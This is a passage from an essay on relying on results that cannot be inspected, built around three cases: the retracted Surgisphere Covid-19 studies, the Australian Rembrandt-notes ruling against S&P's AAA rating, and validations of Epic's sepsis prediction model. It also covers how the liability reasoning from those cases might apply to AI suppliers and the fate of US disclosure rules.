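The day after the Lancet paper appeared, the executive group of Solidarity, the World Health Organization's international trial of Covid-19 treatments, met and agreed to review all the available evidence. It paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of the trial in the meantime, according to *WHO suspends trial of hydroxychloroquine as COVID-19 treatment*. A WHO spokesman later said that the Lancet study "and other factors" had prompted the pause (UNOG, *Bi-weekly press briefing 29 May 2020*, 2020). A question-and-answer sheet from the African development agency NEPAD explained that the group was not judging whether the drug was harmful, and that the rest of the trial would continue.

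National authorities also moved quickly. The British medicines regulator asked for a pause in recruitment for all hydroxychloroquine trials in the country, including those testing the drug as a preventive. France halted trials too and changed its national treatment recommendation.

Unlike most recipients, WHO had its own randomised trial of the same drug, Solidarity, so its safety board could look at that trial's data as well as the published evidence. On 3 June, the day before the retractions, WHO's director-general announced that the executive group had accepted a recommendation to continue every arm, according to a transcript by Rev (2020). Two weeks later WHO permanently stopped the hydroxychloroquine arm. WHO's *"Solidarity" clinical trial for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) explains that Solidarity and the British Recovery trial had both found that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital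 patients.

The Lancet paper was therefore right that hydroxychloroquine did not help these patients. But the randomised trials established this without Surgisphere, and a correct conclusion from unverifiable data is no reason to trust other conclusions drawn from such data.

The pause is fairly easy to defend, because the trial lost less than two weeks of recruitment to one arm and continuing might have exposed patients to a dangerous drug. Some governments also authorised a treatment on evidence of the same quality, which is much harder to justify. In April, Desai, Mehra, Patel and others had posted a preprint (a paper that has not been through peer review) about ivermectin, a drug against parasites. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the first version gave a death rate of 0.7% for patients who took ivermectin and 18.6% for those who did not.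 A second version, which compared matched patients, gave a rate of 1.4% for ivermectin patients, twice the earlier figure. According to the report on MyJoyOnline, the preprint led several Latin American governments to authorise the drug.

The three studies covered different drugs, but all relied on one database, so they were not independent sources in Goldman's sense. An African nonprofit had also promoted a Surgisphere tool meant to help doctors allocate scarce care among Covid-19 patients. It withdrew its recommendation in June, according to The Scientist's *Surgisphere Fallout Hits African Nonprofit's COVID-19 Efforts*.

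### Checking hidden data against public totals

Clinicians and statisticians began to question the Lancet paper within days. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020), gives much of the credit to Watson, Ellis and mostly anonymous commenters on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Watson, a statistician at a tropical medicine research unit in Thailand, organised an open letter to the authors and The Lancet, which 201 people eventually signed. None of the signatories had Surgisphere's data, and the authors had refused even to identify the contributing hospitals.

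The simplest check was to compare the paper's death counts with national totals. *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the paper reported more in-hospital Covid-19 deaths for its five Australian hospitals than the government had counted in all of Australia over the same period. Surgisphere replied that it had put one Asian hospital in the Australian group, and The Lancet published a corrected version of the paper on 29 May. The explanation was possible, but an error like that meant the whole database needed checking, as the letter argued.

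A second open letter, *Expression of concern regarding data integrity and results*, applied the same test to the NEJM paper, with figures that are even harder to explain away:

| Country | Surgisphere's figure, admissions up to 15 March 2020 | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 346 confirmed patients in 3 hospitals | 191 confirmed cases in the whole country by 18 March |
| United Kingdom | 706 confirmed patients in 7 hospitals | No London borough had more than 100 confirmed cases by 15 March |

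The Turkish comparison is stronger than the British one. The public count runs three days longer, which allows for slow test results, and is still little more than half of Surgisphere's figure for three hospitals. The British numbers are suspicious but not impossible. They imply an average of about 101 patients per hospital at a time when a large share of the country's hospital patients were in London, but some of the seven hospitals could have been elsewhere.

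Such comparisons work only if both sources count the same thing and the public total is fairly complete. Official counts in early 2020 missed many infections, but that matters less here because Surgisphere's patients had all tested positive in hospital, and governments were most likely to know about those cases.

Some of the data also seemed implausible. The Lancet paper's African figures implied that hospitals linked to Surgisphere had treated nearly 25% of the continent's Covid-19 cases and recorded 40% of its Covid-19 deaths. These hospitals would also have needed electronic monitoring that could detect a heart rhythm disturbance lasting six seconds. Patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes varied surprisingly little between continents, although one would expect populations so far apart to differ in weight, smoking and chronic disease. The average daily dose of hydroxychloroquine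 was 100 mg above the US recommendation, even though 66% of the data supposedly came from North America.

Critics could also check the paper's figures against each other. The range of uncertainty around an estimated death rate narrows roughly with the square root of the number of deaths, so halving the range takes about four times as many deaths. Watson and colleagues found that the range reported for Australia would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper recorded, which means it was about 30% too narrow (1/√2 ≈ 0.71).

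Journalists then contacted hospitals. The Guardian found that hospitals which had supposedly contributed data had never heard of Surgisphere, according to The Hospitalist.

These methods exposed Surgisphere because its numbers were badly wrong and governments were publishing Covid-19 counts every day. Invented patient records would have passed the first test if each country's total had stayed below the official count. The comparisons would also not detect a faulty analysis of genuine records. The Columbia post raised that problem by questioning why the co-authors had trusted Surgisphere's statistics, even if they trusted its data.

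### The refused audit

When Watson's group asked for the data, Mehra replied that agreements with governments and hospitals prohibited sharing it. The letter then proposed, as a compromise, that Surgisphere release totals for each hospital instead of individual records, and that a group convened by WHO or another respected institution validate the analysis.

With Desai's consent, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel commissioned their own independent review to establish where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete, and repeat the paper's analyses. The reviewers asked Surgisphere to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts, and the full report of its ISO audit to the reviewers' servers. Surgisphere refused, saying that this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements, and the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine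 or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". Desai did not sign that notice. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) gave the lack of access to the raw data as their reason in the shorter NEJM notice, *Retraction*.

Confidentiality is a weak explanation for this refusal, since the reviewers had offered to keep their examination private. If the problem was moving records to another company's servers, Surgisphere could have let the reviewers inspect them on its own servers, as inspectors in other fields have done with confidential material. No one has suggested that the client contracts contained medical records, and they would have shown whether the hospitals had agreed to take part. Even a list of hospital names would have let the reviewers call the hospitals.

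A refused audit does not prove that data are false. The retraction notices stated only that the authors could not validate the sources, which was enough to withdraw the papers because nobody else could support the findings either. The Lancet's editors later called the study "a monumental fraud", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The impossible totals and the hospitals that did not know the company are better evidence of fraud than the refused audit.

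The journals retracted the papers two days after issuing formal expressions of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet, NEJM retract controversial COVID-19 studies based on Surgisphere data*. The Lancet had published the hydroxychloroquine paper with a commentary that depended on it, and did not retract and replace the commentary until July.

### What the journals changed

Both journals had already signed an agreement, organised by the research funder Wellcome, that Covid-19 papers would state clearly whether their data were available. The BMJ reported that the Lancet paper contained no such statement. An official at Wellcome told The BMJ that even a paper based on private records should explain how to apply for access.

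The Lancet announced new rules in September 2020. More than one author must have directly accessed and verified the data, and when academics work with a company, at least one of those authors must be an academic. All authors must also sign a statement that they had full access to the data, according to FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data*. For papers that use large sets of routine health records, editors must find a reviewer who knows the dataset, and very large datasets also need a review by a data scientist.

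Under these rules, one of Desai's academic co-authors would have had to look at the records or sign a false declaration. That is an improvement, but a cardiologist could not have told from a file of 96,032 rows whether the patients existed. Mario Malički, who co-edits a journal on research integrity, thought every author should take responsibility for the data. The public totals were available to the reviewers as well as to readers, and in Offord's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*, Malički also asked how the journal's editors and reviewers had missed problems that readers saw as soon as the paper came out.

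The rules cover what authors must have seen, but they do not require a company to open its database to a health agency or an outside analyst. When The Hospitalist asked a year later what had changed, the Yale cardiologist Harlan Krumholz said that no external authority audits private medical databases and that no journal could do so. He was puzzled that Komodo, a widely used company, advertised records on 325 million patients in a country of about 328 million people. A spokesperson confirmed the figure. Krumholz concluded that researchers who use such databases are still "trusting the companies". Malički thought that universities should guarantee the raw data behind their researchers' papers, but he knew of none that did.

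That leaves readers to do much of the checking after publication, and journals often fail to act on what readers find. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a 2026 article by a journal's editor-in-chief, cites an analysis of more than 17,000 papers that readers had discussed on PubPeer. Only 21.5% of those papers were corrected. Surgisphere's critics got The Lancet to retract a paper 13 days after publication, but that paper had interrupted clinical trials in several countries and attracted the attention of a national newspaper.

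## The Rembrandt notes: investors who relied on a credit rating they could not check

Outsiders never saw the records behind the retracted Surgisphere papers, but a group of Australian local councils did get to see how a credit rating was made. They had bought a complicated investment that the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) had given its top grade, AAA. They lost almost all of their money and sued, and the trial exposed the agency's model, its inputs and its staff's emails. The Federal Court of Australia held S&P liable in 2012, and the Full Court upheld the ruling on appeal in 2014. Russell (2014), in *Liability To Investors For Negligent Credit Ratings*, calls the 2012 ruling the first to make a rating agency liable to investors with whom it had no contract.

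S&P used a conventional simulation, not AI, but the councils too received a finished judgment without the working behind it.

### What the councils bought

The bank ABN Amro designed the product in 2006 and sold a version of it in Australia as Rembrandt notes. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, the trial judge, Jagot (2012), accepted that the product was "grotesquely complicated". Investors effectively sold insurance against companies in two market indices failing to pay their debts. The price of this insurance is called the spread. Investors earned premiums but lost money whenever the spread rose above the price at which they had sold.

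The notes multiplied these gains and losses by up to 15. At that level, A$1 million of notes carried the risk of A$15 million of insurance, so a 6% loss on the insurance would wipe out 90% of the investment. After losses, the multiple was raised towards 15 to win the money back, which ABN Amro compared to a casino gambler doubling the bet after losing. If the notes' value fell below 10% of the original sum, they closed, and investors got back only what was left after fees.

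A AAA rating meant that, in S&P's opinion, the notes had an "extremely strong" capacity to meet their obligations. To receive it, the notes had to fail in less than 0.728% of the roughly 100,000 possible futures that S&P simulated for them.

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), which had long taken deposits from councils, bought A$45 million of the notes and sold some to 13 councils. Spreads then widened in the financial crisis, and the notes closed in October 2008. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)*, Jagot (2013) set out the court's awards to the councils, which total about A$15.9 million before interest. The councils had invested A$17 million, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014).

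### How the notes got a AAA rating

ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and had a good idea of how the agency would test the notes. The bank worked out inputs that would pass and pressed S&P to adopt them. S&P's initial view was less favourable. It had assumed a volatility of 35% for another product based on the same indices, and the notes would have failed the test with that figure and the bank's other inputs.

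Volatility measures how widely spreads swing. ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that the indices' actual average volatility had been 15%, when it had been 28% or 29%. S&P believed the bank and did not calculate the figure itself, although Jagot found it could easily have done so. The trial never established how the bank arrived at 15%.

The error had a large effect because the AAA test depended on rare, bad outcomes. Suppose spreads start at 0.36% and move randomly for a year, in proportion to their level. With volatility of 15%, the worst 0.728% of paths end above about 0.52%. With volatility of 28%, they end above about 0.71%, a rise more than twice as large. In S&P's more elaborate model, spreads tended to return to a long-run average, but higher volatility still worsened the notes' results. Jagot concluded that without this error S&P could not have rated the notes AAA on any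 rational or reasonable basis.

Other inputs were almost as fragile:

| Input | Figure S&P used | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 15% | The actual average was 28% or 29%, and the councils' notes would have failed the AAA test even at 25% |
| Long-run average spread | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% for nine years | The notes failed if the 0.40% period lasted two years |
| Starting spread | 0.36% | The actual spread was 0.294% on the day S&P rated the councils' notes, and they failed at that level |
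| Assumed gain from replacing the insurance contracts every six months | 7% | Defensible, but without it the notes fell below investment grade |

Low spreads hurt the notes because they reduced the premiums investors earned. Jagot called the distinction between one year and two arbitrary, since S&P's only reason for it was that one year gave a AAA result and two years did not.

The rating was reproducible but not robust. The wrong number was inside the model, so the councils could not have exposed the mistake the way Surgisphere's critics did.

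By October 2006 S&P had decided that the 15% figure had to rise to 25%. It still rated the councils' version AAA on 31 October, treating it as a copy of an earlier issue and doing no new modelling. A senior analyst who had worked on the ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model!" Potential investors had meanwhile asked ABN Amro whether S&P had allowed for a cost that arises when a company's credit rating falls. S&P had not, but the bank feared opening "a can of worms" and did not pass the question on.

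### Why S&P owed the councils a duty of care

On appeal S&P admitted that the rating was flawed but denied that it owed the councils anything. ABN Amro had commissioned and paid for the rating, and S&P had no contract with the investors and did not know who they were. S&P also argued that the investors should have made their own inquiries.

The court applied the ordinary law of negligent misstatement. As Russell summarises it, a speaker owes a duty of care if it knows, or should know, that the recipient intends to act on the statement in a serious matter, and if it is reasonable for the recipient to rely on it. The lack of a contract did not matter because S&P knew that ABN Amro wanted to show the rating to investors. S&P also did not need to know the investors' names, because it knew what kind of people they were. De Bruyne (2016), in *Liability of credit rating agencies*, explains that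 the trial judge defined the class of investors as potential buyers in a A$40 million issue with a minimum purchase of A$500,000. S&P could therefore foresee roughly how much money was at stake, and it could limit its exposure by setting conditions on the use of the rating or by withdrawing it.

The councils' inability to check the rating helped their case because it made their reliance reasonable. Australian courts ask whether a claimant was "vulnerable", meaning unable to protect itself from the defendant's carelessness. The councils lacked the inputs and analysis behind the rating, which was the only information available on the notes' creditworthiness, according to Jones Day. The Full Court wrote that the councils' witnesses "did not know what they did not know", according to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*. Even LGFS, a financial firm, counted as vulnerable.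 The court also refused to reduce the damages for any carelessness by the councils.

This is close to Miller and Record's view that how much a person must check depends on the means they have of checking. It also gives suppliers a reason to be open, because an agency that keeps its inputs secret makes its readers more dependent on it, which strengthens their claim against it if it has been careless.

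S&P had a duty to take reasonable care in forming its opinion and to have reasonable grounds for it, but the opinion did not have to be right. Even a sound AAA rating allowed for a small chance of failure, so the collapse of the notes did not prove negligence. The councils won because of how S&P had reached the rating.

### Why the disclaimers failed

S&P's documents told investors not to rely on the rating as investment advice. The courts accepted that the rating was not advice, so this disclaimer did not cover it. The rating was an expert opinion on creditworthiness, and by issuing it S&P implied that it had reasonable grounds for that opinion. Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia* reports that another disclaimer, in a report issued before the sale, did not withdraw that implied statement either.

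De Bruyne describes a broader objection to such disclaimers. Issuers pay for ratings because investors use them, so telling investors to ignore a rating contradicts its purpose. The court said that if disclaimers released S&P from any duty of care, ratings would become "futile". An agency may still warn that it does not know a buyer's circumstances. A disclaimer that goes further must at least be clear and prominent, and the court found that S&P's disclaimer was neither clear nor prominent.

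### Who paid

Jagot held three parties each liable for a third of the councils' losses. S&P had issued a rating without reasonable grounds. ABN Amro had misled S&P and marketed the notes with a rating it knew to be unsound. LGFS had misdescribed the notes and hidden a conflict of interest, since it needed to sell such products to save its business. ABN Amro's false figure did not excuse S&P, which should have checked it.

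Because the councils had trusted their adviser, LGFS, to act in their interests, it also owed them compensation for breaching that trust, and this covered their full loss. Under the 2013 orders, the council of Bathurst could collect up to A$932,957 in total. It could collect all of this from LGFS, but no more than A$310,986 each from S&P and the bank. S&P and the bank each had to reimburse LGFS for a third of what it paid. They also had to split LGFS's loss of nearly A$16 million on the notes it kept.

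The Full Court then limited this division of damages. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* explains that the Corporations Act divides damages only for one type of misleading conduct, and Australia's High Court took the same view in another case in 2015. A defendant that breaks a different provision, such as the ban on materially false statements, can therefore owe the whole loss. If each defendant owed only a share, the victim would have to absorb the share of any company in the chain that went bankrupt.

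### Applying the reasoning to an AI supplier

Suppose the council with the job-training scheme buys its AI agent from a firm that sells such evaluations, and funds the scheme because of the reported 8% rise in earnings. The firm knows who its customers are and how they will use the figure. If it withholds the data and the analysis, the council cannot check the 8%, just as the Australian councils could not check the AAA rating. If the firm had never tested its agent on evaluations with known answers, it would be much like S&P, which relied on a figure it could easily have calculated.

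Some recent legal commentary supports this comparison. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a body backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how English law would treat unintended harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) noted that few cases in this area had reached them. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UKJT thinks the developer of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe a duty to third parties. The developer would have to know, or have reason to know, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for the radiologist to detect. That last condition resembles the Australian idea of vulnerability.

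The supplier's conduct also matters under the statement, as it did in the Australian courts. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a court assessing a false chatbot statement should consider both the output and any carelessness in the chatbot's design, testing or deployment.

The comparison with S&P is much weaker for the company that built the general-purpose model inside the agent. S&P rated one product for one group of buyers, whereas people use a language model for almost anything. The UKJT thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

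Whether an AI supplier has made a statement is also less clear. S&P published an opinion as its own, but an AI system is not a legal person, so a claimant must show that a person or company made or adopted its output. The UKJT expects that this will usually be the business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it, rather than the developer. A consultancy that put the 8% figure in a report under its own name would be easier to sue than one that passed it on as unreviewed AI output.

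This gives disclaimers more force than they had in Australia. A&O Shearman reports that a provider is less likely to be responsible for a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it, although the provider may still imply something about how it tested the tool. A prominent warning on a general chatbot is consistent with what the company is selling. The same warning would be far less convincing from a firm that charges councils for evaluations and then tells them in the small print not to use those evaluations, because under the Australian reasoning it would defeat the purpose of the product.

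Recipients of AI output may also find it harder to show that they were vulnerable. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* concludes that a duty is much harder to establish when investors can assess the risk or pay someone who can. A large organisation can often test an AI system on past cases before relying on it. If it does not, a court may reduce the damages it receives, which the UKJT thinks is more likely in commercial settings. Professionals who fail to validate AI output may themselves be negligent towards their clients.

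Other legal systems may not follow the Australian courts. De Bruyne notes that English courts have been reluctant to make certifiers such as auditors liable to third parties, and that EU rules make rating agencies liable to investors only for intentional or grossly negligent breaches.

Proof would also be difficult. In the Rembrandt case, experts could change one input and see whether the notes still passed. With an AI agent, this may be impossible if the supplier has replaced the model or kept no logs. The UKJT suggests that courts could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. That would help the council, but it would still have to sue before it learned much about the 8%.

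A company that builds an application on someone else's model could end up in a position like LGFS's, but without the right to recover two thirds of the bill. A&O Shearman calls such companies a "squeezed middle", because they may owe their customers compensation that their contracts with the model's developer do not let them pass on. An English hospital faces a similar risk because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The UKJT thinks it could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

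## The Epic sepsis score: hospitals testing a model they could not inspect

The Australian councils had to sue to learn how S&P had rated their notes. Hospitals could more easily check a sepsis score from Epic Systems, an American health record company. Epic kept the model proprietary, but each hospital had its own patients' scores and could find out which patients had developed sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with these outcomes and found the score much less accurate than Epic had reported.

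Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs start to fail, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis.

### How the score reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis score in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that estimates risk by combining pieces of patient information, each with a fixed weight. The software recalculates the score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold.

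Epic could reach customers easily, since 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used its software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals also wanted to improve their sepsis rates because federal agencies judge them on those rates. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using a second version of the model, released in 2022. More than 100 organisations still used the first version.

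Epic gave its customers an information sheet summarizing the first version's accuracy, but hospitals could not use it to recalculate the figure or see how the score would perform on different patients. For the second version, full details of the development strategy are available to customers, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Researchers got Epic's own accuracy figures for that version from two Epic employees in a video meeting.

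### What the Michigan researchers found

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always ranking the two patients correctly gives an AUC of 1.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at Michigan's own medical centre in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The score's AUC was 0.63, much closer to guessing (0.5) than Epic's figures were.

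The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, but a nurse needs to know what an alert means. That depends on three other measures, which change with the alert threshold:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not trigger one.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true.

At the study's threshold, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hospitalisations.

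| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, or about 13%. The figure from the study's unrounded data is 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Two thirds of the patients with sepsis would trigger no alert.

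Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis are far more common. Alerts for 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis far outnumber alerts for 33% of the 70 patients with it. If only 2% of patients developed sepsis and the other rates stayed the same, about 4 in 100 alerts would be true. A hospital therefore cannot assume that another hospital's positive predictive value will apply to its own patients.

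### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Singh told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

Epic's definition of sepsis is practical because no single laboratory test settles whether a patient has the condition, while billing codes are easy to collect and a doctor's order has an exact time. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. Singh objected that Epic had built its model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

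They also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the score rises at 12:15. The alert gives the doctor no new information, but an evaluator who counts it as a successful prediction will overstate how useful the model is. This could happen with the first version of the model because it used antibiotics as an input.

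To measure how much the definition of sepsis matters, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. They then compared the same scores, from 198,494 encounters, with three established definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
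| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUC also depended on which patients were included. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where doctors would find it harder to tell who had sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under the surveillance definition. An accurate report on this model could therefore give an AUC of 0.94 or 0.69, depending on the patients and the definition of sepsis it used.

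The effect of excluding late scores is less clear. When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cut-off. Wong and colleagues used the earliest of the three orders at four other health systems and found only a small drop.

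A hospital has to choose a definition based on what it wants the alert for, not on which one gives the highest AUC. If it wants to treat patients sooner, the relevant scores are those from before the doctor acted.

### Different hospitals and a revised model

Other tests of the first version gave mixed results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

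Researchers from Michigan and two other universities studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022 to find out why the score performed better at some hospitals than others. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

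Epic's second version uses a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold | True alerts per 100 |
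|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

Epic's own tests of this version had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so its figures proved much more accurate this time. The new version also outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct.

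MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Patient mix may also explain part of its high AUC. The typical encounter lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and Emory, compared with roughly a day at the other two, so the MetroHealth and Emory data probably included more of the easy cases that raised the AUC at Mass General Brigham. The thresholds differ widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

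The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers followed this advice. They therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, about 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If we count those patients as missed, alerts caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.60 × 0.70). This is a harsh way to judge a warning system, since many of those patients were probably septic when they arrived. But a hospital that read only "60% sensitivity" would not know they had been excluded.

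The table also counts at most one alert per encounter, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues calculated that if every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one that came within four hours before sepsis. The researchers recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and silence repeat alerts.

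### What a hospital needs to run such a test

These researchers could test the model without inspecting how it worked. They recorded its scores, decided in advance what would count as sepsis, and compared the scores with the cases that met their definition. This produced the kind of track record that computational reliabilists accept as a reason for trust.

The method works for sepsis because the outcome appears in the patient's record within hours or days. When there is no clear outcome, an organisation can compare a model with human reviewers, although the reviewers may also be wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the approval rate rose from 62% under the AI to 84% after clinician review, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals.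 The public knows this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

A hospital also needs enough sepsis cases to test the model. MetroHealth had 1,850 in the analysis, so its sensitivity of 60% had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 50 cases the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to tell a fairly good model from a poor one. The problem is even worse in small subgroups. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions at Mass General Brigham, one patient had sepsis under the surveillance definition and one under Sepsis-3. The AUC was 0.04 under the first definition and 0.80 under the second, and neither is a useful estimate of the model's performance in obstetric patients.

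To test the score, hospital staff have to extract the data, translate a medical definition into database queries, and check the results against real records. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly selected patient records to confirm that their queries worked. A university hospital has people who can do this, but a small rural hospital may not. It could pool its data with similar hospitals, or at least look for a validation done at a hospital with similar patients.

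The best time to test the model is before alerts go live, as Mass General Brigham did, because doctors' reactions to alerts can change the outcome being measured. An alert might lead to early treatment that prevents organ failure, and the evaluator would then count a useful alert as false. An alert might also make the model look more accurate by prompting a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use to help identify sepsis under Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues collected their data while alerts were live, but sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels at all four sites, which suggests that any such effect was small.

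Accuracy tests cannot show whether alerts help patients. In the four-system study, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. That could be enough time to save a life, but only if staff respond. At these systems, 74% to 87% of alerts were false, and staff may stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the alerts, ideally in a randomised trial.

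Hospitals also cannot tell from a low AUC whether a model fails because it was trained to predict a poorly chosen outcome, relies on a misleading input or was tested on an unusual group of patients. The Michigan researchers could explain why their results differed from Epic's because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis. A validation applies only to the version tested, and it can come late. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first version's release, and the four-system study appeared more than three years after the second's. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a supplier prove a model's performance without revealing the model, but hospitals would still have to agree on what counts as sepsis.

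### The federal disclosure rule and its removal

From January 2025, a US federal rule known as HTI-1 gave hospitals some of the information they cannot get by validating a model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. HHS (2023) announced the final rule in December 2023.

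HTI-1 required developers of certified software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists several, including the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to give users access to a plain-language version from within the software and manage the tools' risks.

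A hospital reading such a label in 2018 could have learned that Epic based its definition of sepsis on billing codes, but not that the model's AUC would be 0.63 on Michigan's patients. Disclosure helps a recipient decide what to test and how to interpret the result, but the recipient still needs to run the test.

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing both duties in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. ONC (2025) argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one. ONC had earlier estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but now said these benefits were not appearing. Developers had complained about the cost, and about strict duties that applied to certified record software but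 not to similar tools sold by other technology companies. ONC also cited a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, though extending the requirement to other companies would also have addressed it, and ONC said it lacked the authority to do that. The argument from missing evidence is weaker, because developers had been providing the attributes for less than a year, and independent evidence on the sepsis score took years to appear. A hospital committee that rejects a tool after reading its attributes also has no reason to announce the decision.

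Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that ONC had looked for the wrong readers, because a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams need this information rather than doctors on duty. The label also gave hospitals a record of the supplier's claims to compare with the tool's later performance.

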